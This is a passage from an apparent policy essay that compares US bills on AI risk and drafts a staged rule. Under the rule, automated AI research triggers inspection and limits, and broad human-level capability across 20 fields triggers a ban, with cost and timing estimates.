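MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could automate its own research without deploying anything under the bill. The energy secretary might still be able to request information earlier, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, but the secretary would first have to know there was something to ask about. The Sanders and Casar bill avoids this gap by covering deployment "either internally or externally", as quoted in Reason.

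### Inspection first, a ban later

Under a staged rule, the research trigger brings inspectors and limits on automated research, such as the licences and waiting periods in paragraphs (8) to (10), and the breadth trigger brings the ban. The specialist and the fleet would face limits first, and the generalist would face the ban at once. The design tool would lead to limits only if its work helped take a developer past 75%, and the biology system would fall under the separate law on weapons.

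This design fits the evidence on the fleet better than an immediate ban does. If the regulator misjudges the bottlenecks, the company faces an unnecessary inspection and some delay, but its laboratory stays open. The legislature can therefore set the first threshold fairly low. Inspectors would also have months to learn how the company works before they had to enforce a ban.

Existing proposals already contain similar stages. Aguirre wants licences whose requirements rise with a system's ability, from notifying the regulator to proving the system is safe before building it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes Khanna's planned ban on self-improving AI as temporary, which would suit a first stage. Sanders and Casar combine a temporary pause with a permanent ban, but their precursor list makes research ability illegal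 immediately.

A staged rule depends on the first stage slowing the research, not just recording it. In the specialist's case, inspection alone would leave about ten months between the two triggers and less than five after the second. If the limits held AI's share at 75%, keeping the progress multiplier between 1.5 and 1.7, there would be 12 to 14 months between the triggers and nine or ten after the second, roughly doubling the time available to enforce the ban.

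The second stage also has to begin without a new vote. Companies have rewritten their own safety thresholds as their models approached them, and a legislature could do the same under pressure from voters who liked the products. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill leaves the decision to a later Congress. Even changing its compute threshold would need a joint resolution, and models could improve before Congress passed one.

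The sample clause could include the second stage from the start:

> (11) No person may develop, hold or use an AI system that:
>
> (a) matches or exceeds skilled people in at least 15 of the 20 fields listed in the Schedule; or
>
> (b) the person could bring to that level within 90 days with the tools and compute available to the person.
>
> (12) Paragraph (11) applies whether or not any AI system can do, or is doing, frontier AI research.
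>
> (13) AI systems that work together count as one system.

Paragraph (11)(b) replaces "easily" with a period that witnesses can argue about. For the specialist, it would begin the ban about three months earlier, leaving seven or eight months instead of less than five, even if the first-stage limits had failed. Paragraph (12) covers the generalist, which would escape the ban if it applied only after a developer had passed through the research stage. Paragraph (13) prevents the company with 20 separate experts from avoiding the ban.

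The breadth test is no easier to run than the research test. If human comparisons in each field cost as much as TasteVal's, about $220,000, all 20 would cost $4.4 million, which a government can afford. Time is a bigger problem, because nobody can test in a few months whether a system manages a large organisation well over several years. A threshold of 15 partly solves this, since a system can meet it with up to five of the slowest fields untested. The legislature would still have to choose the 20 fields, and the ban would start much earlier if they were mostly computer work than if they included many physical or long-running jobs.
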